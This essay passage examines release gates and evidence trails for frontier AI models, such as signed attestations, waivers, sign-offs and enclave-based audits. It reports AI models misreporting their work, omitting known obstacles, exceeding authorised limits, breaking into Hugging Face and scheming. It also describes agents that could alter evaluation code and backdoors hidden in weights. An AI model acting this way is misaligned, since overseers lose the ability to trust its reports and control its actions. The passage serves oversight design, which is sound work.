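Tan and colleagues' gate can allow a file through, block it, or quarantine it, which means holding it until a person has looked into the problem. At Larch, the gate finds attestations for the capability evaluation (A), the risk report (C) and the sign-off (D), but none for the safeguard test (B), so it quarantines the model and lists B as missing.

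The team runs the safeguard test on March 12, the model passes, and the engineer requests release again. All four attestations now exist and have valid signatures, but counting them is not enough. The gate should still refuse because the risk team wrote its report on March 9, before the test, and the chief safety officer approved that report. Larch needs a revised report that considers the test result, and a new sign-off.

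Digests are better than dates for checking the order, because a signer can write any date. If the attestation for the risk report (C) contains the digests of the attestations for A and B, those attestations must have existed first, since nobody can compute the digest of a statement that doesn't exist yet. The sign-off (D) can contain the digest of the report in the same way. The gate then follows the links back from D to C, and from C to A and B.

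| What the gate finds for 7c1e… | Decision | What the team has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D are valid and in order | Allow | Nothing |
| B is missing, or names another digest | Quarantine | Run B on the release file, then redo C and D |
| The release engineer signed B | Quarantine | Have an authorised tester run B, then redo C and D |
| C does not cite B | Quarantine | Revise C and obtain a new D |
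| B records 92 refusals out of 100 | Block | Improve the safeguards and test again |
| The signature on A does not match its text | Block | Find out who altered it |

Test results can become outdated even though the model file cannot change. Attackers find new ways around safeguards and testers learn to write better prompts, so an old result becomes a poorer guide to what people can do with the model. A developer might therefore let a safeguard test expire after 90 days, for example. An expiry date also limits the time between the check and the release, when someone may discover a new attack or withdraw a waiver. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) puts the expiry date inside the signed text, so that nobody can extend it without invalidating the signature. For facts that can change suddenly, the paper suggests checking again immediately before the action. Its design also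 refuses, by default, any case that the rules do not mention.

### in-toto

An open-source framework called in-toto already checks whether a series of steps took place in software production. Torres-Arias and Cappos (2019), in *in-toto security self-assessment*, describe how it works. The project's owner signs a "layout", a file that names each step, lists the keys of the people allowed to perform it and specifies how files should pass from one step to the next. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the command they ran and the digests of the files before and after. When a customer installs the product, software on the customer's side confirms that:

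- the right owner signed the layout, and it has not expired;
- every step has a record from an authorised person;
- the files passed between the steps as the layout requires; and
- any extra inspections in the layout succeed.

If one of these fails, in-toto blocks the installation and gives the reason.

The *Layout Creation Example* from in-toto describes a project owned by Alice. Bob may download the code and update its version number, and Carl may package the result. The layout expires after four months. One rule requires the files Carl starts with to match the files Bob finished with. If someone swaps a file between the two steps, the digests will differ and verification will fail.

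This method works less well for safety tests than for packaging. If Carl skips his step, there is no package, but if Larch's team skips the safeguard test, the model file is the same as it would have been after a test, and all the file digests match. The gate can rely only on the signed record of the test. Torres-Arias and Cappos call such a forged record a "fake-check". In their example, an attacker forges the results of a test suite so that colleagues release a product that fails its tests.

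The layout can make forgery harder by setting a threshold, the number of authorised people who must sign for a step. With a threshold of two, someone who steals or borrows one key cannot forge the record alone, although two signers who want the same release date can still agree to sign a false one. Larch's layout might require signatures from the engineer who ran the test and from a colleague in another team who checked the transcripts.

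The example layout would also need to treat unexpected commands more strictly. Each step can include the command that the owner expects, but if someone runs a different one, in-toto normally only warns the customer. That is reasonable for packaging, where people may use slightly different commands to do the same job. A safety gate, however, ought to reject a command that ran ten hostile prompts instead of 100.

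Anyone who controls the key that signs the layout can remove the safeguard test from its list of steps, and an untested model will then pass every check. Torres-Arias and Cappos recommend keeping this key offline and requiring several people to sign. For a safety gate, it would make sense to choose signers who are not responsible for the release date.

### SLSA and Sigstore

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is a set of standards for building software securely. An important part of it is provenance, a signed record of which system produced a file and from what inputs. For a model, provenance could link the release file to a training run and to the weights that the run started from. If an engineer submits a smaller, compressed copy of Larch, provenance can show that the copy came from 7c1e… but not that it behaves like the original.

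Developers may not want to show outsiders all this evidence. SLSA's *Verification summary* defines a shorter signed statement that someone has checked the file. It records the verifier, the time, the digest of the policy, the attestations that the verifier examined and whether the file passed. SLSA notes that a company can use it to keep its suppliers or build process confidential. A regulator who received a summary for Larch would know which version of the policy the verifier applied, but would have to trust the verifier for everything else. The summary adds little if the verifier is another department of the same company.

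Sigstore addresses the problem that people lose their private keys or leave them where an intruder can copy them. To sign a file, a person logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that lasts only a few minutes. Sigstore's public service then records the signature in a transparency log. Tan and colleagues propose that developers write their claims as in-toto attestations, sign them through Sigstore and bind them to the file's digest, so that nobody could reuse a claim about one file for another file with the same name.

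in-toto also has a standard statement for reporting test results, which Xygeni's *Attestation format* lists alongside one for security flaws. A common format makes it easier for a gate to read results from different testing tools, but someone still has to decide which tests to require.

### Emergency overrides

Google Cloud has a gate called Binary Authorization that checks a container (a package holding a program and what it needs to run) when someone tries to deploy it. Staff can override the check in an emergency with a feature called "breakglass".

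According to Google Cloud's *Use breakglass (Cloud Run)*, someone who overrides the gate gives a justification, which goes into the audit log. The system logs the override even if the container would have passed the gate. An intruder might also use the override, so Google has a detector that searches the logs for overrides and reports them as possible attacks, as Google Cloud's *Defense Evasion* explains.

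A gate for AI models needs something similar. Suppose a safeguard on Larch breaks after release, and engineers have a fix ready before the risk team can update its report. Holding the fix back would leave users with the broken safeguard. The gate should let an authorised person release the fix, but it should record the digest, the reason and the person's name, and alert someone outside the release team. The company's rules on waivers should determine who may approve an override.

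A release gate can require staff to justify an override, but it can't check whether the justification is sound, so staff can bypass it by entering "urgent customer need". Reviewers should therefore look at how often staff override the gate as well as why. If a company overrode the gate for 12 of its 40 releases in a year, the gate did little to control what was released.

Google Cloud's *View audit logs for GKE* also lists "fail open" entries, which reviewers should search for. Such an entry means that the system allowed a deployment because it could not reach the checking service. A log with no overrides could therefore still include models that nobody checked. An online shop may prefer to fail open, since a fault in the checking service would otherwise hold up every update. A frontier developer can usually wait a day to release a new model, so its gate should stay closed when the check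 is unavailable.

### The 2026 proposal for language models

Tan and colleagues have adapted these tools to language models. They are mainly concerned that companies build AI systems from parts they did not make, such as weights from a public website or other people's code packages. An attacker can hide malicious code in a model file so that it runs when an engineer loads the model, or train a "backdoor" into the weights that makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a particular trigger.

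Their gate would examine such parts before they entered training, fine-tuning or deployment. It would check the file format, verify any signatures and provenance, and scan for malicious code. In their example, a team downloads a third-party model that has no identified signer and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate quarantines the file and records what is missing and how to fix it, perhaps by converting the file to a safer format. If the company also runs the file in a sandbox and it tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block it.

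The four-page position paper proposes an evaluation but reports no results. The evaluation would test the gate on a compromised software package, malicious files collected from Hugging Face, and models with backdoors. It would measure how many attacks set off at least one rule, how much the gate slows work down, and how often it quarantines harmless files. The rate of false alarms could decide whether anyone uses the gate, because staff who face them constantly will get used to overriding it. The paper acknowledges that scanning files cannot reliably find subtle backdoors.

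The proposal also mostly addresses a different danger than safety frameworks do. The claims accompanying a release cover the file's identity and format, any code inside it, the results of security scans and the permissions it needs. They include evaluation only as a summary of "minimal checks", such as quick tests that the model still works. A model with a known signer, a safe format and no hidden code could pass all of this and still give someone competent help with a biological weapon.

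A developer could keep the same gate software but require attestations of Larch's capability evaluation, safeguard test, risk report and sign-off instead of a quick test. The software would change fairly little, but the gate would then depend on evidence that is much harder to judge than a virus scan.

### When the tested model is not the shipped model

The evidence at a release gate can be accurate but come from a different version of the model than the one being released. In 2025, Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 and advised against releasing it because of how often it schemed and deceived. Anthropic released a later snapshot and said it had largely fixed the cause. As with the red-teaming of Mythos Preview, a log entry that gave only the model's name would not have shown that the tested and released snapshots were different.

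Comparing digests of the weights would catch that mismatch but not changes elsewhere in the system, which can matter a great deal. One such part is the harness, the software that passes tasks to a model and manages its memory and tools. ARC Prize, the organisation that makes a set of reasoning puzzles, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. If Larch solved 11 of its 60 dangerous tasks with a basic harness, it might solve more than the alert threshold of 20 with the one that customers get.

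Testing a model without its safeguards can make it look riskier than the version customers use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will attack anything beyond its permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and Astra in none. The 48% figure is useful because it describes Sol's own tendencies, but customers used Sol with safeguards, which may have lowered the rate.

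The test behind a published score may later change. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026) compared archived copies of Astra's launch page. The hallucination rate, a measure of how often the model makes things up, was 4.2% at first and 2% about three hours later. The rate for the older Sol also fell, from 12.2% to 9.4%, which suggests that the measurement method had changed. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of how the available model performs. Even if so, an auditor who had recorded the 4.2% rate would need the digest of the test and its settings to work out what it measured.

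Fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, can weaken a model's refusals or give it new skills. Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with less precision, and going from 16 bits to four cuts the file to about a quarter of its size. It alters nearly every weight slightly, so the digest changes completely even if the model behaves almost as before. Without changing the weights, developers can also change the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a user's request) or the classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and replies).

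The gate should therefore check a digest for each part that affects behaviour, and the policy should say what happens when one changes. For Larch, it might look like this:

| Part | What the digest covers | What to repeat after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The file that the servers load, after fine-tuning and quantisation | A and B after fine-tuning; a comparison test after quantisation |
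| System prompt | The full text | B |
| Classifiers | Their weights and the scores at which they block a request | B |
| Tools | The list of tools and what each can access | A and B |
| Harness | The code and its limits on time and attempts | A and B |

Each attestation should list the parts of the system it relied on. If the team ran the capability evaluation without classifiers, replacing a classifier leaves that result valid but invalidates the safeguard test. The risk report and the sign-off also lapse, because they described the old safeguard. A single digest for the whole system would be less practical, because correcting a spelling mistake in the system prompt would invalidate every attestation.

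For small changes like that, the policy could accept a short automated test and require the full one only if the score drops. The short test needs enough prompts to detect a drop. If Larch refuses about 96% of hostile prompts, its scores on two sets of 100 will often differ by two or three percentage points by chance. With sets of 10,000, the typical difference falls to about 0.3 points, so a one-point drop should be detectable.

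Small drops can also add up. Suppose the policy allows a fall of up to one percentage point, and each of ten updates lowers the refusal rate by half a point. Every update passes, but the rate falls from 97% to 92%, below the standard of 95%. The gate prevents this if it compares each update with the last fully tested version instead of the version just before it.

Digests cannot cover what a model finds when it searches the web, because the results change from day to day and the developer has no file to hash. The record can only identify the search service and what the model is allowed to do with it. Regular retesting would help, even if none of the developer's own files has changed.

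### Reports by AI agents about their own work

An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools, can do much of this testing. It may then report, "I ran the safeguard test on 7c1e… and Larch passed." The agent can generate that sentence whether or not the test ran. Signing the report does not help if the agent holds the key, because the signature shows only that the report came from the agent.

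OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying on September 28, 2026, that it "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, who gave two reasons: the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, and there were problems with how it described its work to them. Mother Jones reports that it was less honest than GPT-6 Astra about which steps it had taken. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* adds that it sometimes used outside tools when doing so could be risky. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting when a task became difficult, but Jain described a trade-off between that persistence and keeping a model within its limits.

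None of these accounts describes the model faking a safety test. But an agent that misreports ordinary work could misreport an evaluation in the same way, and a gate that relied only on the agent's report would then let an untested model through.

The problem continued in that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section on "blocker deception". OpenAI says in the card, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sister model Sol were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". In the Larch example, the browser failed on eight of the 60 tasks. An agent that left this out could report the correct score of 11 and still mislead everyone about how thoroughly the team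 had tested the model.

OpenAI's card also considers more serious possibilities, in which a model that helps with research alters evaluation code or results, or misleads researchers about experiments. OpenAI warns that such changes could look like ordinary work and, if human reviewers missed them, weaken the safety measures for later models. It presents this as a threat to plan for, and the passages thezvi quotes do not say it has happened.

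In Salfeld-Nebgen's June 2026 proposal, the evidence comes from the systems that did the work. An agent may plan freely, but it cannot carry out a high-risk action itself. It must ask a central service, the hub, which issues a random identifier for that one request and lists the required attestations. The agent collects these from separate systems and returns them to the hub. Each system checks one fact and signs its answer together with the identifier. The agent has none of the signing keys, so it cannot produce attestations itself.

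In one of his examples, an agent tries to deploy new software. The testing system signs a statement that the tests passed and covered 94.2% of the code. The code-review system attests to the number of approvals, and a security scanner attests to the number of known flaws. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier and the expiry dates, and confirms that nothing is missing. It then applies a fixed rule that requires coverage of at least 80%, two approvals, no unresolved comments and no serious flaws. Anyone with the log can later apply the same rule to the same evidence and should get the same result.

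For Larch, the agent would ask to release 7c1e… and receive an identifier. The testing system would load the model, run the safeguard test and sign the result. If the agent never requested the test, it would have no signed result to submit, and the gate would not accept a summary instead, however confident. The identifier would also prevent the agent from submitting last month's result.

The hub can confirm only that a system signed a statement, and Salfeld-Nebgen accepts that a compromised system or a leaked key would defeat this check. An agent with permission to edit the test code could defeat it more easily by removing the hardest prompts, because an uncompromised testing system would then sign a worthless result. The digest of the test would reveal the change unless the agent can also edit the list of approved tests. The testing systems may be independent of the agent, but they belong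 to the developer, so a regulator who distrusts the company gains less from this design than the company does.

Salfeld-Nebgen provides a proof-of-concept program and worked examples, but no test of the system against an agent trying to bypass it. He also leaves the order of earlier steps mostly to other controls, although a successful action can produce a signed receipt that a later action requires. Larch's developer could use such receipts to make the sign-off depend on the risk report.

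A gate would have stopped GPT-6.1 Astra only if its policy had required a passing score on a test of honest reporting. OpenAI had tested the model, so a rule that required only testing would presumably have let it through. OpenAI has not said publicly what score would have been good enough, and the decision seems to have rested at least partly on judgement. A gate can still enforce such a decision by requiring a signed approval, which nobody would have given in this case.

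### Routes that avoid the gate

A gate controls only what passes through it. Torres-Arias and Cappos say that in-toto cannot protect anyone who skips verification. In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, someone has to decide which actions count as high-risk, and the hub has no control over the rest.

Customers can usually reach a model by only a few routes, because they use it through the developer's own service. Employees have many more. A researcher may load a checkpoint directly from storage, start a test in a training cluster or give a coding agent access to an experimental version. Each of these can be legitimate, and none has to go through the software that releases models to the public. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, for example, were still at the research stage.

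The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also concerned its public launch. OpenAI found the problems while testing the model internally, and Digital Trends reports that the company hopes to build future GPT-6 models on the same base model. Later training could correct the faults, so this may be reasonable, but the base model remains in use inside the company, and each model built from it needs its own evidence.

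A developer can cover more routes by keeping the weights encrypted and having the gate release the decryption key only to jobs with the right attestations. A research job might need only a record of isolation and monitoring, while staff use would need the capability evaluation and public release would need all of Larch's steps. Someone who wanted to use an unapproved checkpoint would then have to get around the encryption as well as the release procedure. Some routes would remain open, because the training software must still be able to read the weights as it updates them and some administrators will be able to copy them.

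Removing a dangerous route may be simpler than checking everything that uses it. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off the models' internet access. The computing records that reveal unregistered test runs can also reveal forgotten routes. If a machine has loaded model 7c1e… and the gate has no record of approving it, the model got there by another route.

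## Sign-offs, waivers and internal reports

A release gate can confirm that Larch's chief safety officer signed the release, but not that the officer had read anything first. Many approval systems send an executive a link and an "approve" button, then record a name and a time. If the model later causes harm, the executive can truthfully say that the team recommended release, and nobody can establish what the executive knew.

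### What a sign-off should contain

A useful sign-off is an attestation about the decision as well as the model. Suppose Larch has now passed its safeguard test, on March 12, and the risk team has revised its report. The next day's sign-off could take either of these forms:

| Question | Bare approval | Fuller sign-off |
|---|---|---|
| What did the officer approve? | "Larch" | Weights 7c1e…, with the listed classifiers, system prompt and tools |
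| What did the officer see? | No record | The revised risk report, by digest; both test results; 30 of the 1,200 transcripts |
| Who disagreed? | No record | An evaluator who thinks the capability score is too low, because the browser failed on eight tasks |
| Why go ahead anyway? | No record | Solving all eight would raise the score from 11 to 19 at most, still below the alert threshold of 20 |
| On what conditions? | No record | Customers may not fine-tune the model; approval lapses on June 10 or if a classifier changes |

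The fuller version gives a reviewer enough detail to dispute it. The officer's arithmetic is right, but a broken browser might also have lowered the score on other tasks, and the reviewer can ask whether anyone checked for that.

Dissenters should write their own entries, because an approver who summarises an objection may soften it. The record should also state whom the officer asked. "Four reviewers, no objections" is much better evidence than an empty box, which could mean that the officer asked nobody.

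Software can log whether the officer opened the report and for how long. Three minutes with a 200-page report suggests that the officer did not read it, but a longer time is weak evidence of reading because the file may have been left open unattended. A written reason for the decision is better evidence, though an assistant or a language model could have drafted it. Some signatures confirm only that other people signed, like that of the Boeing inspector who closed the rivet job without looking at the airplane.

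### Ticked boxes in surgery

Surgeons have studied how reliably a completed form shows that the required steps were carried out. The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist has 19 items, which the team goes through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the operating room. Staff confirm, for instance, that they have the right patient and that no sponge is missing.

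*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients before and after the researchers introduced a checklist at eight hospitals in eight cities. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) covered a whole province. It used routine health records to compare patients in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist, and adjusted for differences between patients.

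| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, in eight countries | 101, in Ontario |
| Before | 3,733 patients | 109,341 operations |
| After | 3,955 patients | 106,370 operations |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |

The decreases in Ontario were small enough to be due to chance. The results are consistent with a reduction of up to about 20% in the odds of death, but not with the near-halving at the eight hospitals.

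Lucian Leape, a surgeon and patient-safety researcher, argued in *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014) that many Ontario teams had probably not really used the checklist. The hospitals reported using it in almost every operation, but this was self-reported, and three months is a short time to change how a team works. In his view, ticking off the items doesn't help patients unless staff actually do them. Urbach and colleagues accept that more intensive training or better monitoring of compliance might have produced a larger effect.

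The earlier result may also have been an overestimate. Haynes and colleagues had no comparison hospitals, so some of the improvement could have come from other changes or from staff knowing that researchers were watching. The number of deaths was small, falling from about 56 to 32. At the hospitals in richer countries, which resemble Ontario's most closely, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also have been due to chance.

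Neither study can settle the dispute, because neither assigned hospitals at random. But Haynes and colleagues did measure what teams did, tracking six basic safety measures such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% after. Even under observation, teams using the checklist missed at least one measure for 43% of patients.

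Hospitals in Ontario reported near-perfect completion of surgical safety checklists, yet patients may have benefited little or not at all. So an AI developer that reports a signature on every release tells outsiders very little about its decisions. An auditor could learn more by sitting in on a few randomly chosen release meetings and comparing the discussion with the signed record.

### Who decides at the three companies

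At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, which then goes to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic also asks staff to look for weak methods and gaps in the analysis, and sends their feedback to the board and the Trust so they can see which objections the executives overruled. Some cases need the approval of the board and the Trust. In all others, Anthropic's policy has no procedure for reversing the executives' decision, although a board has other ways to overrule its chief executive.

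The Responsible Scaling Officer also oversees the policy's implementation, proposes changes to it, interprets it in doubtful cases and receives reports that someone has broken it. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critique of the 2024 version, complained that the decision procedure amounted to little more than the CEO and this officer deciding, and suggested strong third-party auditing as a more ambitious approach. The Trust can now request an outside review, but the complaint still seems fair for ordinary decisions.

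OpenAI separates advice from decisions more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group reads a report on the model's capabilities and, if the model has crossed a danger threshold, a second report on its safeguards. The group can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger safeguards. The chief executive, or a person the chief executive designates, appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The same person can reject the group's recommendations or decide without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board can reverse the decision. For European purposes, the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary also oversee systemic risk.

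OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees may request a summary of the test results and the recommendation. An engineer who knew that nobody had tested a model's safeguards could therefore find out whether the group knew. For major deployments, the company also promises to publish its reasons for going ahead, but it may redact or summarise them, so outsiders might not learn that leadership had overruled its advisers.

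A decision on the model Astra shows how quickly such judgements can change. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. It relied on expert assessments and on evaluations from the previous few days. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model at that level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was still rewriting it on August 18. Anyone who approved work on Astra in those weeks should have recorded which standard they applied, because the published framework did not yet contain one for that level.

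Google's framework leaves the decision to an unnamed governance function. The February 2025 version listed three bodies that might approve a response plan, including Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council. Outsiders cannot tell from the current wording who made a particular decision, who could have overruled it or what record to ask for.

### A sound waiver procedure

Each of these companies has rules somewhat like waivers, such as Google's rule that it may skip an assessment for a low-risk deployment. Anthropic says that when it departs from the safeguards in a Risk Report, it should try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. It does not say the same about temporary changes, though a temporary lapse in a safeguard can also be dangerous.

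OpenAI may lower its own requirements if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Requiring public acknowledgement is a strength of the rule, but the rule sets no end date for the lower requirements.

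A full procedure would combine these elements. Suppose that Larch's test server fails on March 8, before the team has run the safeguard test, and engineers expect to repair it by March 15. Twenty outside security researchers have set aside the week of March 11 to study the model. The release lead asks to let them start, and the company records this waiver:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Step and model | B: safeguard test, for 7c1e… |
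| Requester | Release lead, March 8 |
| Approver | Chief safety officer, March 9 |
| Reason | Test server failed; repair expected by March 15 |
| Substitute safeguard | Access for 20 named researchers only; staff read every conversation within a day |
| Expiry | March 18, when access ends automatically unless B has passed |
| Notice | Sent to the board's safety committee on March 9 |

Different people should request and approve a waiver, preferably people with different managers, because someone facing a deadline is poorly placed to judge whether it matters. The reason given for the waiver should be one a reviewer can check, such as a server failure that a repair ticket would confirm, rather than "business need", which is hard to confirm or refute.

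If a waiver allows a test to be skipped, the substitute check has to address the same danger as the test. Having staff read the researchers' conversations with the model does this partially, because staff would notice if the safeguards failed, though perhaps a day late. Repeating the capability evaluation would not help at all. The waiver also needs to say what happens when it expires, or it will lapse while the researchers keep using the model. The board should be told about the waiver immediately, while it can still object.

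### The same test, waived and skipped

Here are Larch's logs with the safeguard test waived and with it skipped:

| Date | B waived | B skipped |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | A: passed | A: passed |
| March 8 | Request to postpone B | |
| March 9 | Waiver until March 18; C: report cites the waiver | C: report |
| March 10 | D: sign-off for 20 researchers | D: sign-off |
| March 11 | R: release to 20 researchers | R: public release |
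| March 16 | B: passed | |

Apart from the waiver entries, both logs would show A, C, D, R until March 16. For those five days, the developer knows the same amount about Larch's safeguards in both cases. The waiver proves only that someone with authority knew about the gap, accepted it and limited who could use the model. If the chief safety officer writes the document on March 20, after a journalist has called, it is an after-the-fact explanation rather than a waiver, and an outside timestamp would show that it was written late.

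Each waiver can look reasonable even when the company has in effect dropped the requirement. A ten-day waiver that the company renews eight times leaves a test undone for 90 days, and a manager could count it as one waiver or nine. The board should therefore see how many days each step went undone, as well as the number of waivers per release. If most waivers concern the same test, the test may be too slow, the rule may be badly written, or staff may be avoiding the test.

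A target of zero waivers would be a mistake, because staff who fear asking for one can mark the step "not applicable" instead. The company should count those entries as well as waivers.

### Reporting a breach from inside

All of this depends on someone making a record. When nobody does, the best evidence may be an employee who knows what happened.

Anthropic's February 2026 noncompliance reporting policy lets employees report suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy formally or raise them informally with colleagues. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* also lists a general forum for suggesting safety improvements, an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, and an anonymous channel for reporting potential violations of the Responsible Scaling Policy. An informal question is often enough. For example, an engineer at Larch's developer who asked about the missing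 safeguard test might learn within minutes that a waiver existed.

Formal reports go by default to the Responsible Scaling Officer, though the reporter may name another recipient. Under the July 2026 policy, the available recipients must include at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any problems it confirms, document the report and its findings, and protect the reporter from retaliation. The board receives a quarterly update on all reports, including those the company could not substantiate. If the company confirms a report that involves a material safety risk, it must tell the board promptly and may tell the public.

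The officer is an awkward default recipient because the officer also approves Risk Reports. An employee who reports that a required test never took place may also be reporting that the officer approved incomplete evidence. The policy sends reports about the officer's own conduct to at least one board member, but someone has to recognise that a complaint about a missing test is also about the officer. An employee in doubt would do better to name another recipient at the start.

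AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) examined the December 2025 version of the policy. AIWI, which campaigns for AI companies to publish such policies, found that Anthropic used an outside service, NAVEX, for anonymous reports, and that the policy seemed to cover research partners and evaluation organisations as well as staff. But it did not cover other misconduct or violations of law, which Anthropic handled under unpublished policies. This could matter when a required safety step is missed, because Anthropic keeps California's specific requirements in a separate compliance framework.

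An anonymous channel cannot hide someone who can be identified from the facts they report. If only three people knew that the team had cancelled a test, the employer can narrow its search to those three. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission that suggest employees have reason to be careful. In 95% of the retaliation cases the Commission documented, the person had first reported internally. This does not mean that 95% of internal reporters suffer retaliation. The figure is high partly because most people report internally first (75% did in the Commission's successful cases in 2021), and because an employer can hardly punish someone for going to a regulator if it doesn't know they did.

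Publishing a policy does not show that it works. AIWI wants companies to also publish the number of reports, the share that were anonymous, the rate of retaliation and how satisfied reporters were. A year without reports may mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel. A high share of anonymous reports suggests that people were afraid but still thought reporting was worthwhile.

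As of December 2025, only OpenAI and Anthropic among six major developers had published their policies; Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Mistral had published at most fragments. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about potential violations of its Preparedness Framework and promises to track and investigate these concerns.

### The warnings at OpenAI

In September 2026, The New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face, warning that staff were not appropriately monitoring the newest models during tests. According to the account, which DT Next republished, the executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security protocols in response.

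Two employees also told the newspaper that colleagues had raised similar concerns for months and asked about vulnerabilities in the type of software the company used to manage day-to-day safety. They said managers dismissed the questions or acted too slowly.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company was committed to safety, took reports seriously and had internal channels for them. He said it had slowed some development and was strengthening security in research and testing, but recognised "a need to move faster". DT Next's report includes no specific denial of the email exchange.

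The account is fairly strong evidence that the warnings took place, because reporters saw the messages. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from employees who spoke anonymously. The Times discloses that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Better monitoring would presumably have given staff a chance to notice the attack on Hugging Face sooner, but the account does not establish that it would have stopped the attack.

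It is also unclear whether OpenAI skipped a required step. The Preparedness Framework lists monitoring of AI agents as a possible safeguard, but OpenAI says the list is illustrative. If no rule required monitoring during these tests, comparing a perfect log with a perfect list of required steps would have shown nothing missing.

Unlike such a log, the emails show that employees had recognised the danger before the incident, that senior people knew of their concern, and that executives gave the release date as their reason for pressing on. An investigator with only the test records could not have distinguished this decision from an oversight. If the company had treated the exchange as a waiver request, an executive would have had to sign a statement of the reason, name a substitute for the missing monitoring and set a date for fixing it.

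Employees also know only part of what happens. Someone on the testing team might not hear that another team had started monitoring the same models, and a worried employee can misjudge the risk. Reports are most useful for helping investigators decide where to look. When OpenAI later reviewed its models' behaviour, it found further cases of unauthorised internet access that nobody had detected at the time. A warning about poor monitoring would have been a good reason to begin that review months earlier.

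## Proving to outsiders that an evaluation ran

Investigators cannot count on an employee coming forward. A regulator or customer who distrusts a developer may want proof that a particular test was run on a particular model and gave a particular result. Repeating the test could provide that proof, but it requires both the model's weights and the test questions, and the people who hold them have good reasons to keep them secret.

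A model's weights cost a lot to train and could be dangerous if stolen. An evaluation's questions lose their value once the developer has seen them, because they may end up in training data, on purpose or by accident, and the next model can then score well from memory. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) point out that an evaluator who tests a model through the developer's ordinary service reveals every question in plain text. The developer can promise not to store the questions, but the evaluator has to trust that promise. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights so that its test questions could stay secret.

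### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected area of a processor that runs known code and can sign a statement about what it ran. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive a private signing key. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the matching public keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the computer's owner cannot read it.

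When an enclave starts, the hardware computes digests of the loaded software and signs them together with a random number chosen by the checker, so that nobody can reuse an old signed statement. The checker compares the digests with the expected ones before sending anything secret. Outsiders must also be able to build the same software from its published source code and get the same digests. Otherwise they know that the enclave is running some fixed program, but not what the program does.

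Two parties who distrust each other can use an enclave to run a program on their combined private data. Both inspect the program, confirm that the enclave is running it, and upload their encrypted data. The program then releases only the result they agreed on. Trask and colleagues give the classic example of two millionaires who want to know which is richer without revealing their bank balances.

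### Attestable Audits, step by step

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, apply this idea to safety tests. Their protocol has three steps:

1. The developer can prepare a smaller version of the model if the original does not fit in the enclave. An enclave quantises the model and signs the digests of both versions, which shows that the small one came from the large one.
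2. A fresh enclave starts and publishes a signed statement of its software with a new public key. After checking the statement, the developer uses the key to encrypt and upload the model, and the auditor does the same with the test program and questions. The enclave then runs the test in a sandbox, so that neither side's code can interfere with the rest of the system. It publishes one overall result, with an attestation that ties it to the digests of the model and the test. Both go into a transparency log, and the enclave shuts down.
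3. The developer serves the model to users from another enclave, which fetches the audit record and refuses to run a model with a different digest. Each user receives an answer with a signed statement linking the model, its audit result, the prompt and the answer.

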